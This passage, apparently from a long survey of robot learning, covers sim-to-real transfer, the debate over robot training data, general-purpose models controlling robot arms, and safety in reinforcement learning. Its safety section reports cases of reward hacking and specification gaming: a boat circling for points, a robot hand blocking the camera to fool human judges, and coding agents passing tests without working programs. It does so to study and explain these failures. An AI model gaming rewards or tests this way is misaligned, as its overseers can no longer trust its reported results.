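| Cautious | 50% | 60% |

Training produces a policy that takes the bold action, which gets more reward and just meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Changing how often each simulator is used in training makes no difference, because all of them underestimate the danger.

One method adds a penalty wherever several simulators' predictions of the next state vary widely. The policy is provably safe if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true mismatch between simulation and reality, and the method kept two real robots within their safety limits. But nobody can measure that mismatch without real data, and an error that all the simulators share may not show up as disagreement. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) instead gives a rule that stops the agent when it seems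 to have left its training conditions, and proves limits on how often the agent stops during training and how much it loses in the new environment before stopping.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that when no simulator matches reality, copying the best simulated policy can't efficiently reduce the loss much below the size of the mismatch. But under certain conditions, a simulator can still teach a robot how to explore. Exploring takes less precision than finishing the task, because a robot can learn how an object moves just by bumping into it. When a real robot arm had to push a puck, direct transfer failed in all six trials. The arm succeeded in all six when it used simulator-trained exploration to collect real data and then learned from that data. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second method had the advantage of real practice.

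### Imperfect training and rare disasters

The randomization theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum, which neural networks rarely do. If training leaves the average return across 100 simulators 1 point below the best possible, the total shortfall of 100 points could all come from the one simulator that matches the real robot.

Maximizing the average score across simulators can also produce a policy that fails on the real robot, even when training is perfect. Suppose a careful policy earns 100 points in each of 1,000 simulators. A faster one earns 101 points in 999 of them, but breaks the robot and earns 0 in the last. The faster policy averages 100.9 points, so training selects it. If the real robot behaves like the one in the last simulator, it breaks every time. For training to select the careful policy, the designer would have to score a broken robot at about −900 points or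 set a separate limit on breakages. Either way, the designer must anticipate the breakage, and at least one simulator must be able to produce it.

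## Comparisons of simulated practice, real robot data and general-purpose models

The proofs describe how much an imperfect simulator can reduce performance, but not whether a team should use one. The team could instead record people operating real robots, let the robot practice on its own hardware, or control it with a general-purpose model. Each option has serious advocates, and the evidence changed a great deal in the second half of 2026.

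### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robots have no comparable archive. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, called this a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. For example, a training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) holds about 11 trillion words, which would take about 91,000 years to read at 230 words a minute without stopping.

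A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would take a century to record 100,000 years of experience. Comparing this experience with reading is imprecise, since nobody knows how much movement teaches as much as an hour of reading. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work.

Simulation could quickly close the gap in the amount of practice, but it lacks varied scenes that behave like real ones, and somebody has to build them. The block-lifting arm described earlier practiced about 780 times faster than real time on one consumer GPU. At that rate, 1,000 such GPUs would produce 100,000 years of practice in under seven weeks, all of it at lifting the same block.

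### The case for rebuilding real scenes

Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robotics will follow the same path as language models. Chatbots trained only to imitate text were often confidently wrong, because a confident guess usually resembles the right answer more than an admission of ignorance does. RL made the models more reliable by scoring whole answers. Robot policies trained by imitation also have reliability problems. Laboratories currently fix these by having people correct the robot in situations that its own errors lead to, much as the teacher program corrected ANYmal's student policy. Vedder considers it untenable to do this by hand for every new task.

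The remaining option is reinforcement learning (RL). Vedder is highly confident that the winning method will be to rebuild real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, practice there, and return to the real robot.

World Labs, which acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, is trying to turn this into a product. Its engineers record a robot, its sensors, its surroundings and a few demonstrations of the task, and rebuild them as an interactive scene. They then vary the objects, clutter, lighting, physics and camera position to create thousands of versions. In one check, two real arms and their simulated copies packed a box using the same recorded actions, and the objects moved very similarly in both.

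The company says its policies learn complex tasks with no real-world training data and then run for hours on physical robots. However, real measurements and demonstrations go into building the scene, even if the policy never trains on them directly. Simulation reduces the recording needed, since one recorded task can yield thousands of practice scenes, but someone still has to record every new kind of task.

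### The case for real robots

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argued instead in his 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI" that substitutes for real robot data are compromises, much as a spork is both a poor fork and a poor spoon. In his view, simulated practice, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers help only with behavior that the substitute can produce, that works on the real robot, and that looks similar enough in both for the model to carry it over.

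Levine expects this overlap to shrink as models improve, because a stronger model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing. Engineers can hide the differences, but doing so also removes information the model could have used. He accepts other data as a supplement that adds general knowledge, but objects to using it to avoid collecting robot data.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the main product of this approach. In March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, a model that could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left" but could not carry them out, according to Understanding AI. Later that year Google created RT-2 by further training a vision and language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 took a camera image and an instruction and output numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Its largest version ran on four chips outside the robot and produced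 only one to three commands a second (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Newer VLAs can do some of the chores that seemed too hard for robots in 2025. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whose list of chores Brooks cited, set 15 challenges in September 2025 and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. This is strong evidence against the view that such tasks needed a breakthrough in touch sensing. However, a household robot would have to do the same chores every day, and completing a challenge once is little evidence that it could do so reliably.

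### Mixed data and practice on hardware

Few experiments compare these training sources on the same task. Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues did so in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) and found that adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised real-world performance by an average of 38% on a robot arm and a humanoid.

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining* (2025), Adam Wei and colleagues looked more closely at one simple task, in which a robot used camera images to push an object across a table. They trained more than 50 policies on different mixtures of simulated and real data and tested them in over 1,000 real trials. Simulated data helped most when real demonstrations were scarce. Performance leveled off as they added more simulated data, but adding real data raised the level it reached.

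The best policies had also learned to tell simulated images from real ones, and a small visible difference between the two helped. This counts against Levine's argument, because when the physics differ, a policy that can distinguish simulation from reality can act appropriately in each, instead of using a compromise that suits neither. His argument is stronger when there are no real demonstrations, because the policy then cannot learn how reality differs from the simulation.

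Practice on real hardware can also work well. Jianlan Luo, Levine and colleagues tested it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The robot started with a small set of demonstrations, then practiced each task for one to two and a half hours while a person corrected it. The tasks included inserting a memory module into a circuit board and fitting a timing belt. The reinforcement learning policies succeeded in all 100 trials on nearly every task, while imitation policies trained with a similar amount of human help averaged about 50% success.

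So a couple of hours of real practice was enough to remove most failures, at least in a fixed setup with a person standing by. Each policy could do only one task. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a VLA called π*0.6. The company trained the model on its own attempts and on human corrections, and reported that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, including making espresso and folding laundry.

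Simulated practice gave a comparable gain in Choi and colleagues' experiment, more than tripling a VLA's success rate on a real arm. Neither experiment tested whether spending the same money on real practice would have done better. The results suggest that training should start with imitation and continue with practice, in simulation or on a real robot.

### How a general-purpose model moves a gripper

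General-purpose models offer a way to skip most of this. Google's SayCan system used a language model in 2022 to divide a chore into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to carry out each step. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, can also specify the movements. If it has to lift a cup, the usual loop is:

1. A program sends the model the instruction, the latest camera images and the current position of the gripper. It may add depth measurements and a description of the gripper's shape.
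2. The model reasons about the scene and replies with the gripper's next position, or with a short piece of code that computes it.
3. Ordinary software works out which joint angles put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and the robot's own controller drives the motors.
4. The program returns new images, often with the difference between the commanded position and the one the gripper reached.
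5. The model corrects its aim and continues. It can also save notes and code for later attempts.

As with AdA, the model's weights stay fixed and it improves only through its record of earlier attempts, but here that record consists of notes a person can read.

The choice of interface matters a great deal. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several interfaces on the same two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells training data. The easier test had one object and one container. In the harder test, the robot had to pick the named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

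| What GPT-6 Astra did | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote a program in advance to detect objects and plan movements | 60% | 30% |
| Chose from a list of ready-made movements, using text descriptions of the scene | 25% | not reported |
| Looked at the images and controlled the gripper as it went | not reported | 90% |

The difference between 6 and 18 successes out of 20 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The written program usually identified the right object, but it failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, because nobody had anticipated them. A model that monitors the attempt can adjust to a clamp when it encounters one.

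Written programs can be much more reliable if the tasks are known in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes ACE-CaP-0, a system in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop programs for eight tasks on a two-armed robot. The team then ran each task 30 times without calling a large model. The programs succeeded in 92% of trials, the best rate in this group of experiments on real robots. The tasks differ from Toropov's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

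A general-purpose model can also plan while a specialized policy controls the movements. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026) summarizes an experiment on tasks that require memory, such as finding an object after it has been covered. Astra chose each intermediate goal, the VLA π0.5 carried it out, and a small model checked whether it was complete. The combination succeeded in 79% of episodes, almost 35 percentage points more than the best published system that had no access to the correct intermediate goals. It queried Astra fewer than four times per episode.

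### Anthropic's tests before Astra

Two months before Astra's release, most general-purpose models could not do this. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several companies with different robots and interfaces. On simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5% when it controlled the arm's movements itself, and several models completed none. Specialized VLAs mostly score above 90% on the same benchmark.

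Much of the models' difficulty was in judging position. Berman and colleagues gave them a red cross that they could move over the gripper camera's picture to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. For a walking robot, a compass reading helped more than any of the visual overlays. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference to most results.

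The researchers also had general-purpose models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), by accepting, changing or replacing each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone because the supervising models overrode good proposals. Mythos Preview did this more than some weaker models. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, the stronger models sometimes succeeded. Supervision therefore helped only where MolmoAct failed, and the models were not yet good at recognizing those cases.

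Legged robots were even harder for the models to control. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. When a ready-made walking policy handled the legs, models could steer a simulated robot dog through simple courses, but they lost track of its position in longer ones. On a real robot dog, no model completed one loop of an office corridor. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a trash can but misjudged it as safely to one side and steered the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

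An earlier Anthropic trial with the same kind of robot had a more impressive result because it mostly tested programming. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 tasks such as connecting to the robot dog's camera and writing software to drive it. Two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, had completed four of these tasks in August 2025. The team using an older Claude model took 181 minutes, and the team without Claude took 361. Opus 4.7 completed the same four tasks in under 10 minutes on average.

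Opus 4.7 could not make the robot dog push a beach ball back to its starting point. It moved the dog behind the ball and then lost control of it. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people could do it with a hand-held controller after some practice. Pushing a ball requires quick corrections as the ball moves, whereas connecting a sensor is like other software work. According to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Anthropic has also tested Claude with a DJI drone in Project Pilot.

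### Real arms since September 2026

In Astra's first widely shared demonstration, an OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm costing about $150. Astra used the arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the result was good by the fifth attempt. People choose demonstrations like this because they are impressive, so repeated trials are more informative.

According to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can land in the bowl despite an error of several centimeters, while fitting the puzzle piece requires accurate contact. The industrial insertion policy described earlier, a narrow specialist, was still far better at such tasks.

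The robotics company XDOF runs a broader test, Ember-0, with 16 tasks for a two-armed robot and 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts per model, chance can't explain the difference. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier valid attempts. This is notable because cloth and rope are among the things simulators model worst, and GPT-6.2 Astra may not have practiced in a simulator.

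Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating for each policy. The top two policies in November 2026 were general-purpose models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a policy will outscore its rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra led π0, Physical Intelligence's 2024 vision-language-action model, by about 800 points, which means odds of about 100 to 1.

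The odds measure how often Astra wins, not by how much, so they don't mean that it is 100 times as capable. Reliability on individual tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best policy for each task was at least 80% reliable on 25% of tasks in August 2026 and on 43% in November. That share had taken the whole previous year to rise from 17% to 25%.

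Playground, which sells evaluations of robot policies, also extrapolates from results on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark on real robots. The best general-purpose model finished one in ten of the benchmark's hardest tasks. If the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, but at the average pace of the past two years it would finish only about a quarter. The faster forecast rests on three months of data, and much of the rise came from two models released within eight days of each other. The slower forecast may be too cautious, given how much the field has changed, but the range is too wide to support firm plans.

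### A simulated humanoid and a simulated contest

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test that followed the firm's October work with physical arms. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model practiced for five episodes in different scenes and could write notes and code. The testers kept only those files, then gave the model ten new scenes. Each scene started from the same copy of the files, so the model could not learn from one test episode to the next.

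GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model reached the goal in every navigation episode without disturbing the packages in its way. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

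The piano and abacus tasks need some precision, but a large part of the problem is working out what to press, where a language model has an obvious advantage. The laundry task needs no calculation, but the model has to repeatedly grip a soft, shapeless object and get it through an opening until the chair is empty. Artificial Analysis tested the models only in simulation, so their failures with cloth could also be partly due to how the simulator represents it. XDOF's T-shirt result suggests that at least some handling of cloth is possible on real hardware.

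Results from another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, suggest the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a promotional account of the October results. The difference is too small to matter. Both did better than specialized policies at following instructions and understanding spatial relations. But on general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, all four general-purpose models in the contest scored below a specialized policy called Paimon.

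The testers also removed parts of the control loop. Removing information about how far the last movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80% and lengthened the average attempt from 33 minutes to 58. Without a history of its actions, Astra placed a block in a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts is a very small sample, but the failures are easy to explain, since without a record of failed attempts the model has no basis for changing its approach.

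In another task, Astra recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instruction mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It could pick up a phone and a network cable but not plug them in. It also could not lift a bowl with a five-fingered hand, even when the testers described the shape of the fingers and palm.

### Delay and cost

Universe agents had to act in real time. A robot arm above a table can often pause while its model computes the next command, because the objects on the table stay where they are, but a legged robot that pauses falls over. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The models they tested took two and a half to five seconds to produce one command, so the researchers paused the simulator between replies. Real-time control would require cutting that delay by a factor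 of 200 to 400. The small policies that ran ANYmal and the A1 already achieve much of that speed.

| Test | What the model did | Time or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toropov | Controlled the gripper directly | About $5 per episode |
| Le Fil Robotique's RoboMME account | Chose goals for a VLA | 81 seconds per episode |
| Playground, hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks | Controlled real robots | About 30 minutes and $115 per completed task |
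| EconoTimes' ACE-CaP-0 account | Wrote programs in advance | No model calls during the trials |

Most of the $115 goes to failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. At the same cost per attempt, a robot that succeeded nine times in ten would cost about $13 per completed task. That is still far too much for picking up cups, but it might be acceptable for rare jobs that nobody has programmed a robot to do.

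Roboticists disagree about how much of this a general-purpose model will eventually take over. Williams quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could both reason and control the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton objects that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot, so a small local model would still have to take over if the internet connection failed. Making the large model more capable would not solve the connection problem. Faster chips would reduce the delay. The RoboMME result shows that a large model can already decide what to do while a small one moves the arm.

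The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that general-purpose models also handle reworded instructions better. CaP-Agent0, which uses a large language model to write code that controls a robot, did about as well as the vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5 when testers moved the objects, and much better when they reworded the instructions. A VLA learns to connect words with movements from a limited set of demonstrations, whereas a large language model's training text contains the same request phrased in many ways.

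### What this means for the Universe idea

A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which can use a keyboard and mouse as well as a gripper, comes close to the single agent that OpenAI wanted from Universe. RoboColiseum's testers ran Astra on four robots with the same control software. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, goes further and suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot or internet-connected device as they already use digital tools.

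It is unclear whether practice with computers produced the skill with robots, but there is some evidence of a connection. OpenAI promoted Astra as much better than its predecessors at operating computers and showed 3D models it had built, which gave people the idea of trying it on robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their robot ratings. This makes sense if the model controls the robot by writing code.

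But the newest leaders are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points above the trend, which multiplies its odds of winning a comparison by nine. Adjusting for general intelligence scores as well only reduced the gap to 362 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86, and the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini, the coding percentile rose more, from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Something other than coding must account for the difference. Playground believes that companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, although its data can't confirm this.

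Vedder states as fact that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on videos filmed from a person's point of view and on recordings of people operating robots, but OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. By contrast, Ilie and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's June 2026 account that Claude's progress with the robot dog did not come from a concerted effort to improve robotics. That statement covers Opus 4.7 but not the much stronger Fable 5.2.

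How Astra was trained matters to the dispute over data. If it learned from large amounts of robot recordings, it is in effect a very large vision-language-action model (VLA), and its success supports Levine's position. If it learned mainly from text, images, code and computer use, its success comes mostly from general pretraining. It could also have practiced in physics simulators. CaP-Agent0's developers trained a small language model this way, rewarding it whenever its code made a simulated robot succeed, and The Decoder reports a large improvement.

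Even on the interpretation most favorable to OpenAI's 2016 plan, Astra's training followed a different order. Universe's agents started from scratch, whereas Astra had a vast amount of human knowledge before it controlled a robot. Conventional software also still turned Astra's chosen positions into joint movements. The common interface has proved useful, but whether practice across software environments leads to physical skill remains untested in these models, because no developer has released two versions that differ only in their computer training and run both on the same arm.

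## Training experiments on safety: wrong rewards, simulator faults and dangerous exploration

A policy can score highly in training and still be unsafe on a real machine. The reward may reinforce the wrong behavior, or the simulator may allow something that real physics does not. An agent that practices on real hardware may also do damage while learning. Researchers have seen all these failures in experiments, often by accident.

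### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published about two weeks after the release of Universe, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players usually try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

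The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. Its score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

Some made-up numbers show how the boat can score more by circling than by racing. Suppose a two-minute race passes 40 targets worth 100 points each, for 4,000 points. A circle that takes 7.5 seconds and hits three targets earns 300 points. In two minutes the boat can complete 16 circles, which earn 4,800 points.

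The learning algorithm worked, since it found a policy with a high return. The fault was reward misspecification, which means that an agent could maximize the reward without doing what its designer wanted. The AI Incident Database classifies the case (*Incident 65*) as a specification failure that involved only software. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way* that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon. A designer therefore has to check the reward and the environment together.

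OpenAI suggested letting agents learn from human demonstrations or human feedback, but neither is a complete solution. Dharna and colleagues describe a later OpenAI project in which an agent first learned to imitate people playing Minecraft and then trained with RL to craft items. The agent discovered that clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the window made the item appear in its inventory, though the item couldn't be used. The reward program counted this as success, so the agent never learned to make the tools it needed next.

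In a 2017 experiment with human feedback, people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the ones that looked closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to stay in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

OpenAI's third suggestion was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them. OpenAI also warned that an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes are much higher.

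### A real robot opens the wrong drawer

Rewards for robots can fail in equally simple ways. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it.

Many researchers now use a learned reward model instead, a network that scores camera images of the robot against its instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested a reward model called Robometer on a task in which an arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained the same starting policy in simulation with different rewards, then ran the results on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each row of the table:

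| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of whether the right drawer was open | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer would have looked good on success rate alone, even though errors with the wrong drawer almost tripled. The difference between 24.2% and 10.0% is probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval is 4 to 25 percentage points.

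Robometer also looked accurate beforehand. It usually scored successes above failures, but mainly because in most failures the arm made little progress. It could barely distinguish a success from an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. When training also penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point, the best new policy changes the share p of each outcome according to its score r:

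p_new ∝ p_old × exp(r/β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the start. In simulation the starting policy opened the right drawer about 17% of the time, opened the wrong one 14% of the time, and failed in some other way 69% of the time. Suppose these outcomes score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The shares become 31%, 23% and 46%. The wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores lower than the right one, because it replaces attempts that scored lower still.

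Luo and colleagues tested the explanation in a block-stacking task, where they used it to predict correctly which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The explanation also led to the correction in the table, which was to redraw each video with every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

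### Do stronger agents still exploit rewards?

Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that correct rewards would become more important as algorithms improved, because better algorithms can find intricate loopholes that weaker ones miss. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which sometimes pass the tests they are given without writing a program that works properly.

*SpecBench* (2026) compared models' scores on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, but even the strongest had some gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to tools exploited a flaw in a task. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

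General ability may matter less than the kind of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, its variant trained with RL. This is suggestive, but it covers only one family of models.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on a series of text games that could be won by cheating. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often took several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

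*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested eight models on 20 programming tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline. It concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the cheating problem that users reported in earlier ones. More of the eight models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. Stronger models may therefore look better on a fixed set of tasks because they can solve more of them honestly. If so, the problem may return on harder tasks.

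The prediction that stronger agents would exploit rewards more has not held up as a general rule, but greater ability alone has not reliably solved the problem either. None of these tests involved robots.

### Surfing on boxes and jittering feet

A correct reward doesn't help if the simulator's physics lets the agent earn it in a way that would be impossible in the real world. The navigation agents that slid along walls did this. Dharna and colleagues describe stranger cases from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The seekers climbed onto a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at the right angle.

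In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure with a 1.2-kilogram, four-legged robot they built. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the feet, which pushed the simulated robot forward, but the real robot could not move this way. The team then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the simulated robot stopped sliding. Policies from the corrected simulator all made the real robot walk in the right direction, but the one that performed best in simulation ranked sixth out of ten on the real robot.

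A policy like this can be dangerous as well as useless. Rapid reversals heat the motors and wear the gears. If the policy depends on a push that only the simulator provides, a larger robot may lose its balance and fall on someone. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people nearby.

One remedy is to keep the policy away from motions the simulator models poorly. The robotic fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) learned to swim in a simple simulation that left out much of how water behaves. Its designers limited how fast its commands could oscillate, which kept it close to the moderate movements they had used to calibrate the simulator. The policy worked on the real fish. But the team never tested a policy without the limit on the real fish, so it isn't certain that the limit was necessary.

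Simulator faults can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that put a can in a basket. In a single step, the simulator registered the can as inside the basket's wall and threw it out. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. Removing an overlap of 2 centimeters within one millisecond, for example, requires a speed of 20 meters per second. When the researchers replayed the same actions but removed the overlap over several steps, the attempt counted as a success. If the reward had been for throwing the can far, RL would have reinforced the error.

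### A learned simulator with no falls in its data

Learned world models have faults of their own. In a 2018 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, an agent practiced the game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) traced a similar failure to its cause. The researchers trained networks that accurately predicted an ANYmal robot's motion in recordings held back from training. But policies trained inside these networks fell in all 80 episodes when the researchers tested them with ordinary physics. The networks had predicted that at most 0.2% of 512 episodes would end in a fall.

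None of the 10,000 rows of training data recorded a fall, so the networks had no examples of what leads to one. RL then drove the policies toward states about seven times as far from the recorded data as those reached by a policy that worked. A learned simulator therefore needs data on failures, which has to come from letting a robot fall, either in reality or in a conventional simulator.

Training on real hardware avoids simulator faults, as Lupu and colleagues point out, but it does not correct a bad reward. In a 2002 experiment, also in Dharna and colleagues' collection, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a real circuit that would produce a steady signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers.

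### The cost of learning on a real robot

Trial and error on hardware can also damage the robot. The Open Ant learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, but practice wore holes in its feet, and in one trial a leg broke. Its designers gave it oversized motors, and for one learning method they cut the initial period of random movement to about four minutes.

These precautions are reasonable for a very light robot. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a factory arm that may flail early in training and hit somebody. A barrier, or a switch that stops the arm when a person approaches, would prevent this, but not every machine can work behind a barrier.

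### Constrained reinforcement learning

OpenAI proposed to treat safety as a limit on the agent's behavior. In constrained RL, the environment reports a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for each collision. The agent has to solve

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode, and d is the limit. A common method uses the Lagrangian,

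J_R − L (J_C − d)

in which the multiplier L acts as a fine for each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximize this expression. Meanwhile the training program raises L if the cost is above d, and lowers it, though never below 0, if the cost is below d.

Suppose an episode is one day's work for a delivery cart, and the policy only chooses the cart's speed v. The cart averages v collisions a day and earns a return of 10v − v². The limit is 2 collisions a day. For a given L, the best speed is 5 − L/2, and after each round the program adds J_C − d to L:

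| Round | Multiplier L | Collisions a day | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 2.38 | 18.1 |
| After many rounds | 6 | 2 | 16 |

The designer sets the acceptable number of collisions, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have had to guess the right value. At a penalty of 3, the cart still has 3.5 collisions a day, and at 10 it stands still.

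But the cart exceeds the limit in every round before it gets there. If each round were a real day, the cart would have six more collisions in total than the limit allows. The limit also applies only to the average, so a cart that has no collisions for 99 days and 200 on the next day would still meet it.

### From Safety Gym to real robots

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested this method on Safety Gym's 18 simulated tasks with safety limits. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile objects. The table gives results relative to PPO, a standard RL algorithm, trained without any limit. TRPO is closely related to PPO. CPO, or constrained policy optimization, calculates a new penalty at every update.

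| Method | Return | Cost above the limit after training | Average cost during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but the agents lost two-thirds or more of their return. They still had about a quarter as many unsafe events during training as the agent without a limit, which could mean many broken objects on real hardware.

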